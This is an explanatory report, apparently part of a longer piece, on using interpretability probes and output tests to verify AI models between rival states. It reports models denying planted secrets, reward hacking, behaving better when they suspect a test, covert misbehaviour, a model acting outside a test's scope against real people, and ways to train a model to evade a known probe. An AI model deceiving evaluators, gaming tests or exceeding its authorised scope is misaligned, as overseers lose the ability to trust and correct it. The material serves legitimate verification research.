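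The researchers gave an AI agent a transcript, a description of the behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder (the verbalizer method behind Anthropic's figures) or an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about activations. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This was true for two target models and three families of predictor, and trying to get the agents to use the tools better made no difference.

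The tools helped in some cases. For example, the natural-language autoencoder's description of the coding error helped the agent see that the parameter names had caused it. But other descriptions missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled out the gains. The tools nearly always picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agents could usually see both in the transcript already. They needed to know whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the tools' output almost never included this.

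Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the more sophisticated ones that developers use these tools to study, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave a clearer internal trace. Developers also often use the tools to find out what a model believed, not to predict what it will do. But a claim about belief usually implies a prediction. For example, finding that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence, and that researchers should ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations.

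In the running example, this weakens the causal claim, that the model behaves well because it registers a test, more than the claim that it registers a test at all. A host that wants to make the causal claim should support it with a steering experiment as well as a probe.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool reveals. The inspecting state could have a language model read the 10,000 transcripts, without any activations, and flag those that look like tests. The program on the host's premises could then count the transcripts that both methods flagged, adding only 14 bits to the output. A large overlap wouldn't refute the host's claim, since a model would be expected to represent a test where the text looks like one. But it would mean that the probe had added little to what a careful reader could see in the text.

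### A trick that worked better than reading activations

Tests on outputs sometimes do better than tests on internals, even when a model is hiding something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions hidden in a simple code, and the third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. The researchers then gave another language model evidence from various techniques and measured how often it guessed the secret.

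The most effective techniques in all three settings used prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. Techniques based on the model's internals also consistently improved the guesses, but by less.

Prefilling requires no access to activations, but it does require control over the start of the reply, which not every public interface allows. A host could easily allow this inside the sealed program. In the running example, the program could start each reply with "This conversation looks like" and compare the probabilities of "a test" and "a real request". If the transcripts that the probe flagged also scored high here, that would support both methods, since they don't share training examples. But the added words mention testing, so they might create some of the awareness they are meant to reveal. The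 secrets in the experiment were also simple facts that the researchers had planted, so the method might work less well on a tendency that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

Developers are cautious about their own tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards research that can help with safety now or within 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind the year before. Two governments therefore can't count on a complete explanation of the model to settle a disagreement about what a probe detects.

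### Where internals showed what outputs did not

The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when the transcript leaves out the relevant information. In one example from Cywiński and colleagues, the model's answer was that it had no information about the user's gender, while its middle layers gave strong signals for words associated with women. They chose their examples for clarity, but these still show that a model's internals can contradict its answer.

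Anthropic found something similar in a model it had not trained to keep secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizer descriptions showed signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and that other methods supported this finding. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a verbalizer did better than those without one, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The CHIVE result was the opposite. A likely reason is that agents had to discover a hidden fault in the misaligned model, while in CHIVE they already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit.

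Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in how they are graded, and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits from such results, but others could easily test the finding on open models.

An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku went further by changing the model's behaviour instead of only reading its activations. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked the model 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Someone who saw only the second set of answers might have concluded that the model didn't know the subject.

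Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, even with the harmful sentence still in the prompt. This is much better evidence of what a feature does than a high score on labelled examples, because the researchers predicted the effect of suppressing the feature and then observed it. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. A rival state could repeat such a test while seeing little of the model's output, since the result is a count of correct answers, but it would need permission to steer the model.

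Internals may also become more important as outputs become less informative, since a model that solves problems without writing down its working leaves less for an outside reader to examine. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, competition problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

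### Models that suspect a test

Even a valid probe can mislead about real use if the model behaves differently during tests. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers can't yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended, so it matters whether their behaviour in tests is typical.

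Experiments suggest that some models behave differently when they consider that they might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted remarks about evaluation into o3's reasoning, and covert misbehaviour fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They also found that removing such remarks made the model behave worse.

Suppose the two states look for deception with a perfect probe and find none in 10,000 transcripts. As a rule of thumb, finding no cases among *n* means, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the transcripts and deceives only when it doesn't, only 400 transcripts provide any evidence. The limit then rises to 0.75%, 25 times as high. It may be higher still, because the model may also have had little reason to deceive in those 400.

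A host might dismiss bad behaviour during a test by arguing that the model thought everything was simulated. The same argument could be made about the test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had left the internet connected, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

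Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that explanation by re-creating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An inspecting state could reasonably apply the same rule, and give good behaviour less weight than bad behaviour if the model suspected a test.

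The same incident shows that two parties can agree on a result and still dispute its meaning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If two cooperating organisations can't settle this, rival governments will probably find it harder. A valid probe for test awareness would help, because they could compare the model's behaviour in conversations where the probe detects awareness and conversations where it doesn't.

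### Allowing for the possibility of cheating

Suppose the host says its model has no hidden deception, and the two states agree on a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. A clean result then has a probability of 90% if the model is harmless and 10% if it is deceptive, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The inspecting state can multiply its earlier odds that the model is harmless by this ratio to get its new odds. If it started with even odds, a clean result would raise them to 9 to 1, a 90% chance that the model is harmless. An alarm would shift the odds toward deception by the same factor.

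Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the host fakes a clean result whatever the test finds. A clean result can then come from a fake, or from an honest test in the remaining 70% of cases:

*harmless model: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93*

*deceptive model: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37*

The ratio falls to 0.93/0.37, or about 2.5, and even odds become only a 72% chance that the model is harmless. An alarm still has a ratio of 0.63/0.07, or 9, because only an honest test can produce one. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a little distrust can outweigh a good test.

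Improving the probe would help little. With a 30% chance of a fake, even a perfect test would give a clean result a ratio of only 1/0.3, or 3.3. Halving that chance to 15% with the same test would raise the ratio more, to 3.9. Repeating the test helps even less if the host decides once whether to cheat. Two clean results would have a combined ratio of 81 if the host were certain to be honest, but only 2.8 with a 30% chance of faking.

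A developer can also train a model so that a known probe misses what it was built to detect. Even if the host returns every number honestly, a 30% chance of such training reduces the value of a clean result about as much as a 30% chance that the result is fake. Securing the machine doesn't help with this, but a probe the host hasn't seen might.

The alarm's ratio stays at 9 only if nobody fakes alarms and the host is equally likely to cheat whether its model is harmless or deceptive. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

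| Assumption | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 9 | 9 |
| 30% chance of a faked clean result | 2.5 | 9 |
| 30% chance of a faked alarm | 9 | 2.5 |
| 30% chance of a faked clean result, 10% of a faked alarm | 2.3 | 4 |
| The host fakes a clean result 60% of the time if the model is deceptive, and never if it is harmless | 1.4 | 3.6 |

In the last row, an alarm is weaker evidence of deception because a host with a deceptive model usually hides the alarm, so a larger share of the alarms that do appear are false ones about harmless models. A clean result is very weak evidence that a model is harmless, since the hosts that cheat are the ones with deceptive models.

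Either state might want to fake an alarm, for example to win a slowdown or justify sanctions. The inspecting state can fake one only if it controls the machine or the test data, for instance by mislabelling the known cases. Before the run, both states should therefore ask which result each would prefer and whether it could fake that result. If the host controls the machine and has been calling for a joint pause, its rival should be more sceptical of an alarm than of a clean result.
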